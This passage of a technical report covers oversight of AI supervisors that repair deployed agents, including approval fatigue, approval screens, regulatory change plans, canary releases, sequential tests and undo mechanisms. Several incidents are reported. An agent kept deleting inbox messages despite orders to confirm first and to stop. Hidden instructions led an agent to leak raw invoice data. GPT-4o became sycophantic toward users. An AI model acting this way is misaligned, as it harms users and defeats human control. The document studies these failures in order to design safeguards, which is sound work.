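| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

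Replacing one action rescued between about a third and almost half of the failing runs. The supervisors did not measurably harm the good runs, mostly because the replacement was a refund or an email that still let the agent finish its task. But the figures for good runs are averages, so a broken run and an improved one can cancel out. The five supervisors also intervened in good runs only 17 times in total, which is too few to rule out a serious rate of damage.

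Canale and Soulis tested whether the supervisors were recognising the weaker agents by their style and stepping in whenever they saw one. This could have been the case because all the failures came from three weaker agents and most of the good runs came from a stronger one. For four of the supervisors, they added six good runs by the weaker agents. Across all the good runs, supervisors intervened in 8% of cases involving a weaker agent and 18% of those involving the stronger one. If they had been judging by style, they would have intervened more often with the weaker agents.

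A bigger problem for the refund shop is that 71% of the runs in this test were failing, compared with 2% of the shop's conversations. Canale and Soulis deduct five points for each intervention to account for the disruption. With that deduction, GPT-6 Luna gains 27.9 points on a failing run and loses an average of 0.8 on a good one. If 2% of conversations fail, the gain is 0.56 points per conversation and the loss is 0.78, so the shop would be better off without GPT-6 Luna. The two leading supervisors would still improve the shop's results overall, although 25 good runs are a small sample for a forecast about 9,800 conversations a day.

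For at least one model, skill at diagnosis was a poor guide to skill at intervening. When GPT-6.1 Sol could read the whole run and knew that it had failed, its single replacement raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it acted live on the same runs, the gain was 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between the two. A company should therefore test a supervisor at the job it will do before letting it act without asking.

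### What a human reviewer adds

A person can know things that no copy of the system contains. An employee might know that the warehouse will soon split more orders into two parcels, which would make the sentence about delivery dates much riskier next month than it looked in last month's conversations. A person can also answer for the decision. People also catch bad repairs. Meta's engineers rejected most of the patches they reviewed, all of which had passed automatic checks.

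An approval requirement works only if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Because a model can misapply an instruction to ask first, the supervisor's repairs should go through a gateway that can't install them until someone has approved them.

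Even then, the reviewer may be slow to answer. Published response times can be misleading about this. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that recommends how to contain computer intrusions, and reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to human approval. But its breakdown of those seconds ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, and includes no time for the analyst to read it. A reviewer who is asleep or in a meeting could add hours, and every hour of delay does some harm.

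### Approval out of habit

People who receive many requests tend to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

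An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check as the alternative to manual approval, so it has an interest in the comparison. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people might be more careful with their own systems. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the test environment, because it occurred under the same conditions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

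*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver and shouldn't count as evidence of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

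In the refund example, applying the repair without asking has an expected cost of £52,500. Asking a reviewer who stopped only 13.6% of bad repairs would reduce that only slightly, to about £52,100. If the reviewer stopped only 5%, the expected cost would be about £52,700, because the delay would cost the shop more than the reviewer saved.

A proposed repair may get more attention than a routine command, though. Claude Code also shows users its plans before starting work, and they reject 39% of them. One well-prepared repair a day is more like a plan than a routine command. If the supervisor sends 50 a day, its reviewer will probably start approving them without reading them closely.

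### Approval without understanding

Paying attention to a request isn't enough if it doesn't show what the change will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

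In one study, 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Twenty people saw each version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
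| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Even on the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused 14% of the harmless ones, which can do harm too. If the shop's reviewer stopped bad repairs and refused good ones at those rates, the expected cost would be about £49,500, more than the cost of the test.

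The refund repair would look just as harmless on an approval screen that showed only the new sentence, "look up the delivery date before deciding". The reviewer also needs to see how many conversations the sentence fixed on the copy, how many it broke, and a few of the broken ones in full, including the one with the customer who had two parcels. The screen should take these results from the test software, as Hossain and colleagues take theirs from a trusted record, and not from the supervisor's description of its work.

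The shop can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is in practice more independent than its settings suggest. It recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends slipping in wrong proposals that the software will block even if a reviewer approves them. For the refund assistant, one could be an instruction to use the first delivery date on every order. If the reviewer approves it, the shop knows not to rely on the approvals.

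### Approving a class of changes in advance

A company can ask people for fewer decisions, and better ones, by having them approve a whole class of repairs once. Vallabhaneni and colleagues divide the actions of their security system by how easily someone can undo them. The system gathers information freely, takes reversible steps such as quarantining an inbox after an automatic check, and waits for a person before doing anything irreversible, such as wiping data. (The paper is inconsistent here, since it also says that every change to the infrastructure needs human approval.)

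Restoring the refund assistant's old instructions doesn't reverse the refusals it made in the meantime, so the fact that the instructions can be restored isn't enough to decide whether the supervisor may change them without asking. The approval also has to cover how the shop will test the change.

Rules that people set in advance don't necessarily block more overreach than case-by-case decisions. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action as it came up. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the case-by-case decisions did.

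The reason seems to be that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a request came, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under standing rules, a person had approved 133 at the time. The conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rules. But if the shop chooses "ask" for most kinds of repair, it will face the same requests as before.

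Medical regulators have a more demanding version of advance approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device, which is a poor fit for software that improves through retraining. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, and it applies to AI-enabled medical devices, but the plan's three parts would suit a refund assistant too:

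1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The shop's list might allow the supervisor to add or remove one sentence, in a marked section of the instructions, that tells the assistant to look up a field in the order record.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The shop could require a non-inferiority test on 10,000 fresh conversations and a separate test on orders with several parcels.
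3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks. The shop's would name the customers most likely to lose a valid refund and state which test protects them.

The plan can include automatic changes. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, the FDA wants manufacturers to state whether they will install each change automatically or manually, and whether every device will get the same version. A supervisor could therefore install a repair without asking if the plan described it and it passed every test.

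Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, the manufacturer has to assess a change under the normal rules if the change is not in the plan or the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. A significant change probably needs a new submission before installation. Installing a change that failed its pass mark would deviate from the plan. Deviations generally make it illegal to sell the device, and the FDA can seize it.

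The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar exemption for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

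A shop's refund assistant is unlikely to fall under either set of rules. For a supervisor that repairs a medical device or a high-risk system, however, several kinds of repair would fall outside both exemptions:

- a repair that nobody planned, such as connecting a new data source or switching to another company's model after an unexpected failure
- a planned type of repair that misses the performance limits in the plan
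- a repair that gives the system a new purpose, for example by letting software that flags urgent scans also recommend treatment.

An unplanned change doesn't always need a new assessment. Correcting a misspelt label, for example, wouldn't affect safety or compliance. But a supervisor is most useful for failures that nobody foresaw, and larger repairs to those wouldn't qualify for the exemptions, which cover changes planned in advance. A manufacturer might try to plan for "any change to the instructions that passes the tests", but the FDA asks for specific modifications and would probably reject such a broad description. The supervisor could still write and test an unplanned repair within minutes, but a significant one would have to wait for people to authorise it.

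## How is a repair released to live users, and what stops it?

A repair that has passed its tests and been approved should still reach users in stages, because both the tests and the reviewer can miss something. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends staged release for safety-critical controllers, starting with a stage in which the new version affects no one.

| Stage | Who gets the repaired version's answers | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
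|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | Crashes, slow responses and changed decisions on today's requests | How customers respond |
| Canary release | A small share of customers, such as 1% | Customers' reactions and severe faults | Small or rare harm, and problems that appear only at high volume |
| Gradual expansion | Perhaps 10%, then 50% | Smaller effects, and strain on shared tools and staff | Harm that takes weeks to appear |
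| Full release | Everyone | Slow and seasonal harm | How the old version would have done, unless some customers stay on it |

The shop first has to specify exactly what it is releasing. For an agent, that can include the instructions, tools, permissions and approval policies as well as the software, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). Lonkar adds that the new version must not change itself during the canary, because the version being observed would then no longer be the one that passed the tests.

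### Shadow running

Shadow running is the full parallel deployment described earlier, used as the first stage of a release. The repaired assistant receives a copy of every message, but no customer sees its answers.

The shadow must not carry out any tool call that changes something. Discarding the shadow's answer doesn't reverse a payment it has made, so with access to the real tools it could refund every customer twice, send a second email, or cancel an order the live assistant had kept. A gateway should therefore let the shadow look things up, but record its other tool calls without running them.

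If the live assistant pays a refund before the shadow looks up the order, the shadow may find the refund in the record and refuse the claim, which would look like a regression. The shadow therefore needs the record as it stood when the message arrived. To continue after a payment, it also needs a simulated confirmation, so the comparison is most reliable before the payment.

Shadow running can cover all 10,000 daily conversations without putting any customer at risk, and both versions receive the same requests. If they reach the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so people need to judge only the disagreements. If the versions disagreed on 2% of conversations, people would have 200 to review each day, which would take just under seven hours at two minutes each.

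Like replay, though, shadow running is no longer a fair test once the two assistants would ask the customer different questions. To learn how customers respond to the repaired assistant, the shop has to let some of them talk to it.

### The canary and its comparison group

A canary release needs a control group on the old version, because the failure rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the repair. A courier strike, for example, could double the number of disputed deliveries in a week. If the shop compared the canary with the previous week's average, it would withdraw a good repair during the strike and might keep a bad one during a quiet week.

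Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for a widely used release tool, recommends comparing the canary with a separate baseline rather than with the whole production system. The baseline runs the old version, starts at the same time as the canary and receives the same amount and type of traffic. For the refund assistant, that means two random groups of 100 conversations a day. The shop should assign customers rather than single conversations to the groups, so that someone who comes back the next day gets the same version.

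A canary can be limited by more than its share of traffic. Lonkar suggests also limiting which tools the new version may use, how many calls it may make and which data it may read. For an agent that changes records, he thinks shadow running or approving each action may be more suitable than a live canary. The refund shop could run a canary and have an employee approve each of its payments for the first day.

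A hospital robot has only one body, so it has no traffic to split between the old and new software. For such systems, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) runs the new version in a parallel simulator.

### How long a canary takes

At 1% of traffic, the canary handles 100 conversations a day. If the repair breaks 1% of conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once in about 300 conversations, or three days. Even then it would be hard to notice, because the usual 2% failure rate produces about six other failures in those 300 conversations.

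To detect the fault, the shop has to distinguish a failure rate of 3% from one of 2%. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group, or arm, is:

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here, p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.03 and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 3,800 conversations per arm, which takes 38 days if each arm gets 100 a day.

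| Share of traffic in the canary | Conversations a day | Time for a 1% fault to appear once (95% probability) | Time to tell 3% from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3 days | 38 days |
| 5% | 500 | 14 hours | 8 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7 hours | 4 days |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.4 hours | 18 hours |

A canary detects severe faults much sooner. The bad sentence in the earlier cost example spoiled 300 conversations a day, raising the failure rate from 2% to 5%. Detecting that increase takes about 600 conversations per arm, or six days with the canary at 1% of traffic. In that time the canary would spoil about 18 conversations. Releasing the sentence to everyone and taking five days to notice would spoil 1,500.

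*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises sending 5 to 10% of traffic to the new instructions and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund shop, that means 500 to 2,000 conversations. With 500 conversations under each set of instructions, old and new, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to about 5.3%. With 2,000 under each, it would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 3.4%. The advice is reasonable for catching severe faults, but a repair that adds 100 failures a day would often pass.

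These figures also assume that the shop knows which conversations failed. Having people check all 7,600 at two minutes each would take about 250 hours. A language-model judge would be cheaper but much less sensitive. Most of its flags would be false alarms, so at the rates Dubey measured, it would flag 6.2% of conversations in the control group and 6.7% in the canary. Telling those two rates apart takes about 38,000 conversations per arm, or more than a year if the canary gets 1% of traffic.

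### Stop rules

A stop rule sets out in advance which results end the canary and return its customers to the old version. It can act without human approval, because a mistaken stop costs only a delay, while a missed fault goes on harming customers. The shop would need several kinds of rule:

| What the rule watches | Refund example | When it stops the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Serious single events | The assistant tries to pay £10,000 on a £40 order | At the first one |
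| Technical health | Errors, response times, cost per conversation | When the canary exceeds a fixed limit |
| Behaviour | Share of conversations that end in a payment or go to a person | When the canary clearly differs from the control group |
| Outcomes | Wrong refunds, complaints | When the canary is clearly worse, perhaps days later |

The behavioural measures are particularly useful for agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists an abnormal pattern of tool calls and alerts about leaked data among the triggers for a rollback. If the repaired assistant starts paying half as many refunds, the shop can find out within hours, before the refused customers complain.

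Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe canaries for Netflix's streaming software, where one measure is how long a video takes to start. Two versions can have the same average delay even if one makes a few viewers wait much longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays. They also count successful starts, because a video that never starts has no delay to measure. The refund shop should likewise count completed conversations, because customers who give up produce no wrong refund.

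### Why repeated looks need a different test

The shop will want to check its canary every day, or after every failure. An ordinary significance test gives the stated false-alarm rate only if the shop checks once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, because each extra check is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold.

Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They applied two standard tests and a sequential test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. With the usual 5% threshold, the standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries. The sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks the results, raised none.

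In a simple sequential test for the refund canary, the shop could keep a score that starts at 1. Each failure in the canary multiplies the score by 1.2, and each failure in an equally large control group multiplies it by 0.8. The shop stops the canary if the score reaches 20.

If the repair has no effect, the next failure is equally likely to come from either group, so the expected score after it is unchanged:

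0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then guarantees that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the shop can check the score after every conversation without increasing that chance.

Seventeen canary failures in a row would stop the release. If the repair raised the failure rate from 2% to 3%, the test would stop it after about 150 failures on average, which takes about 30 days with the release at 1%. An unlucky test can take much longer. If the repair raised the failure rate to 20%, the test would stop it after about 21 failures, in roughly a day.

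A test that allows checking the results at any time needs a wider margin of uncertainty. Lindon and colleagues draw an uncertainty band around each version's distribution and stop when the two bands no longer overlap. By their formula, the band after 1,000 observations extends 8.7 percentage points on either side, compared with 4.3 for a test that allows only one check.

Their test also needs a rule for ending the canary when a repair is harmless, since such a repair might never trigger a stop and the canary could run forever. Lindon and colleagues end it once they can be confident that any difference is smaller than a tolerance set beforehand. This is the non-inferiority test again, and it is slow at 1% of traffic. If both versions of the refund assistant fail 2% of the time, showing that the repaired one is no more than half a percentage point worse takes about 9,700 conversations per arm,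 or 97 days, even if the results are checked only once, at the end. A week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a repair does no harm.

At Netflix, the sequential tests took 65 seconds to detect a fault that slowed the start of playback, and 11 seconds to detect another that stopped some devices from playing at all. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Those times depend on Netflix's high traffic, and a team with 100 canary conversations a day can't expect similar ones.

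### Urgent repairs

A 1% canary is a poor fit for an urgent repair. In the earlier cost example, a good sentence saves £1,000 a day, so keeping it at 1% for 38 days loses the shop about £37,600 in savings.

A larger canary can finish sooner without harming more customers. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 2% one takes 3,800 canary conversations whatever the canary's share of traffic, and a bad repair causes about 38 extra failures among them. At a 50% share, the shop has its answer in 18 hours. A small share helps most when harm is severe or is discovered late. If customers take five days to report a wrong refusal, a 1% canary handles 500 conversations before the first complaint and a 50% canary handles 25,000.

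For an urgent repair, the shop could therefore start with 1% of users for a few hours to catch crashes and badly wrong behaviour, then move quickly to 10% or 50%. It would have to rely on replay and shadow running for evidence about smaller harms. If that is still too slow, the shop can make the repair less urgent by holding doubtful payments for an employee to review while the test continues.

Skipping the gradual release is dangerous, even for a change that seems harmless. In December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers against a critical security flaw. An internal testing tool didn't support the new size, so engineers switched the tool off using a separate system that releases changes without a gradual rollout. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about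 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

### Automated release at Uber

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards the company introduced in the first half of 2025 for predictive machine-learning models, not conversational agents. Uber's platform supports more than 400 uses of such models, runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and serves more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Many models retrain daily or weekly, so people can't supervise every release closely.

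A new model is first tested on historical data. It then runs in shadow mode alongside the live model, a step included in more than 75% of critical online uses. Teams can write their own comparisons for this step, while the fully automatic version checks only whether the predictions have drifted. Next, the model receives a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits, the platform automatically restores the last good version.

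Uber also scores how well each group of models is protected, including how many releases had a shadow test and how many live models have monitoring and alerts. By mid-2025, over 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. These figures measure how widely teams use the safeguards, not how many bad models the safeguards stopped. Uber says problems that once lingered for days now surface within hours, but it doesn't give the number of problems or the false-alarm rate.

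*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, gives a rough estimate of the benefit for ordinary software. It reports that the navigation company Waze believes canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google, which promotes the release tool involved.

Uber's account shows that a company can automate releases on a large scale. But the limits that trigger its automatic rollback are technical. The refund assistant's bad sentence would pass all of them, because a wrong refund takes no longer than a right one and causes no software error. Uber plans to add behavioural measures for agents, such as how often they break a policy or invent facts.

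### Bad changes that passed their tests

Even behavioural tests can miss the effect of a single instruction. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from April 2026 that resembles the refund repair. Anthropic's new model tended to write too much, so the company told its coding agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the word limits four days after releasing them.

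Two other changes had already made the agent worse in March. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like vague, inconsistent deterioration, and Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A supervisor that wrote one repair a day and gave each a 38-day canary would have 38 canaries running at once. To tell their effects apart, it would have to assign each repair to customers at random, independently of the others, or release fewer repairs. For changes that could reduce quality, Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

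A more serious failure occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People, rather than an AI supervisor, designed, approved and withdrew the update, but it went through most of the stages that a supervisor would use.

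According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's offline tests generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the test results and released the model because of the positive signals from users.

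The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Adding more users to the live comparison would probably have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the harm. The comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred and how much they used the model. The update had added the same thumbs ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns to please them can score well in this comparison even when it is sycophantic.

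Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and live comparison overrule the expert testers. OpenAI largely agrees. It now lets concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and has promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It is also adding tests for sycophancy and plans to let volunteers try some models before release. A supervisor that released every repair that tested well and satisfied users would have released this update too.

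The refund assistant could fail in the same way. If a new sentence made it pay everyone who asked, complaints would fall and satisfaction would rise, and a canary release judged only on those measures would expand to every customer. To catch the fault, the shop has to compare the refunds it paid with what it owed, including refunds that nobody complained about.

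## What can be undone if the repair fails?

A stop rule can restore the refund assistant's old instructions within minutes, but the customers who talked to the faulty version will still have received wrong refunds, refusals and emails. A reversibility score such as GuardedAct's should therefore consider both whether a component can be restored and whether its effects on the world can be reversed.

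In the earlier cost example, restoring the old instructions doesn't correct the 1,500 conversations that the bad sentence already spoiled. The shop doesn't know which of the 50,000 conversations the faulty assistant handled in those five days they are. Reading them all at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. It would be faster to rerun them on the copy with the old instructions and have people check only the conversations in which the decision changes. If 5% change, that is 2,500 conversations, or about 83 hours. The old instructions also produced mistakes, so people would have to compare each decision with the refund policy.

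### Restoring the component

To restore a component, the supervisor needs a record of its earlier state. *MatOS* (2026), a paper on an agent system for materials research, describes two ways that agent frameworks keep such records. LangGraph saves checkpoints, while DeepSeek Harness keeps an append-only log, which lists every event in order and never overwrites one. Software can rebuild an earlier state from the log by replaying the events with their recorded tool results.

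The saved state has to include everything the repair changed. If a repair added a sentence about delivery dates and also altered the order lookup, removing only the sentence leaves an untested combination. Removing an old repair creates a similar problem. Suppose the fifth of ten repairs turns out to be harmful. Going back to the version before it also removes the five later repairs, which may be good. Removing only the fifth keeps them, but each passed its test with the fifth in place, so the shop would have to test the new combination. It could run the older version in the meantime.

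### Reversing the effects

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Both actions stay on record, and some of the harm often remains.

| Effect of the bad repair | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A valid refund refused | Pay it and apologise | The customer has waited, or has gone to another shop |
| A refund paid by mistake | Ask for the money back | Many customers may not return it |
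| An email with the wrong decision | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on the first email |
| An order record deleted | Restore it from a backup | Any changes made since the backup are missing |
| A wrong note in the assistant's memory | Delete the note | Later decisions may have relied on it |

Compensating actions can go wrong too. If the program that pays the missing refunds crashes halfway and restarts, it could pay some customers twice. Each correction therefore needs its own identifier, so that the payment service can detect and ignore repeats.

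Delaying an action is often easier than compensating for it. Email services that let people "unsend" a message for a few seconds usually do so by holding the message back. The refund shop could hold each payment for a day and cancel it if a check finds a mistake. But if nobody notices the faulty sentence for five days, a one-day hold stops only the last day's payments. The delay helps only if the shop uses it to check the payments, or if it lasts longer than faults usually take to appear.

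In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an AI agent's actions. They argue that people can judge an action's outcome more easily than the code that would produce it, so the agent should act first and a person should then check the result and reverse it if necessary. Some deletions can be made reversible, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. Keeping every past version would take a lot of storage, so the software can group actions and save the state only between groups. A user can also require atomicity, which means that the system returns to its starting state unless every step of a task succeeds.

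Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement" for actions that nobody can reverse, which means limiting what the agent may do. An agent might be allowed to read emails but not send them. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address, but refuse to let the agent deal with a bank.

The refund shop could combine these ideas by having the assistant take reversible steps first. It would prepare the refund and update the order record, then send the payment and the email only if both steps succeeded. If the update failed, there would be no payment to recover. This order protects against a task that stops halfway, but not against a wrong decision carried out without errors. Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it in time. Patil and colleagues warn that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive late, by which time other work may depend on those actions.

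### STRATUS: undo with a proof

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses undo to support a formal guarantee. Like GuardedAct, STRATUS repairs cloud services, not AI agents. Separate language-model agents detect failures, diagnose them and carry out repairs. A fourth component, the undo agent, mechanically reverses repairs that fail.

STRATUS measures how badly the system is doing with a severity score:

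severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The three weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A service agreement might promise that pages load within two seconds.

Each repair is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps as a whole or reverses as a whole:

1. Record the state of the system.
2. Run the commands in order.
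3. Measure the severity again. If the system is running and the severity is no higher than before, commit the repair, which means keeping it. Otherwise, abort it and restore the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting property "transactional no-regression". It states that, outside a transaction, the severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the failure. They make three assumptions:

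- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No transaction contains more than a fixed number of commands, which they set at 20.

The proof uses induction to show that, after every step, the severity is no higher than its initial value, b. This is true at the start, so it remains to show that no step can break it. Suppose the severity is no higher than b before a step. If an agent only reads logs, nothing changes. If STRATUS commits a repair, the rule ensures that the severity is no higher than before, and so no higher than b. If it aborts the repair, exact undo returns the system to its previous state, where the severity was also no higher than b.

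The paper's examples show why the rule waits until the end of a transaction:

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity outside the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| Upgrade a service to a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |

Moving work off a machine reduces capacity until the work restarts elsewhere. A rule that checked every command would have stopped this repair at a severity of 18, before the severity could fall to 9. In the third case, the severity kept rising, so STRATUS restored the earlier state and could try another repair.

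Before STRATUS changes part of the system, it saves that part's current state on a stack. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states, starting with the most recent. Kubernetes, the underlying platform, makes this easier because it stores a description of each service's intended state and keeps adjusting the service to match. Restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change.

STRATUS rejects agents' commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Where possible, it also tries commands in a "dry run", which reports what they would do without changing anything.

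### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using models from 2024. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69.2% of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems and 50% of ITBench's 18. The benchmarks' own agents, also using GPT-4o, solved 46.2% and 9.2%. With GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3, STRATUS solved 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems.

They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

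| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries, but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. Retrying without undo solved three problems, only one more than a single attempt, while retrying with undo solved nine. This is good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder, although the difference comes from only six problems.

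On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. STRATUS solved eight of its nine problems by restarting components, which happened to remove the simulated fault. A real configuration error would still be there after a restart. Success on ITBench depended mainly on whether the alerts had cleared, so a temporary repair could count the same as a lasting one.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) retested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their team overlaps with the one that built STRATUS. They used 90 problems, including 34 from the two earlier benchmarks, and checked whether the fault itself was gone. In half the runs, they added "noise", brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. They also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model.

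| Problems | Noise | Repaired by STRATUS | Repaired by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench | No | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench | Yes | 68.6% | 73.5% |
| 13 with new kinds of failure | No | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| 13 with new kinds of failure | Yes | 30.8% | 76.9% |
| All 90 | No | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90 | Yes | 61.1% | 76.3% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's high score without noise. But STRATUS scored only slightly higher than Claude Code without noise, and well below it with noise. A disturbance that began during a good repair could raise the severity and make STRATUS undo the repair, though the researchers didn't establish whether this happened. They also didn't test STRATUS without undo, so the benefit seen with GPT-4o may be smaller with a stronger model.

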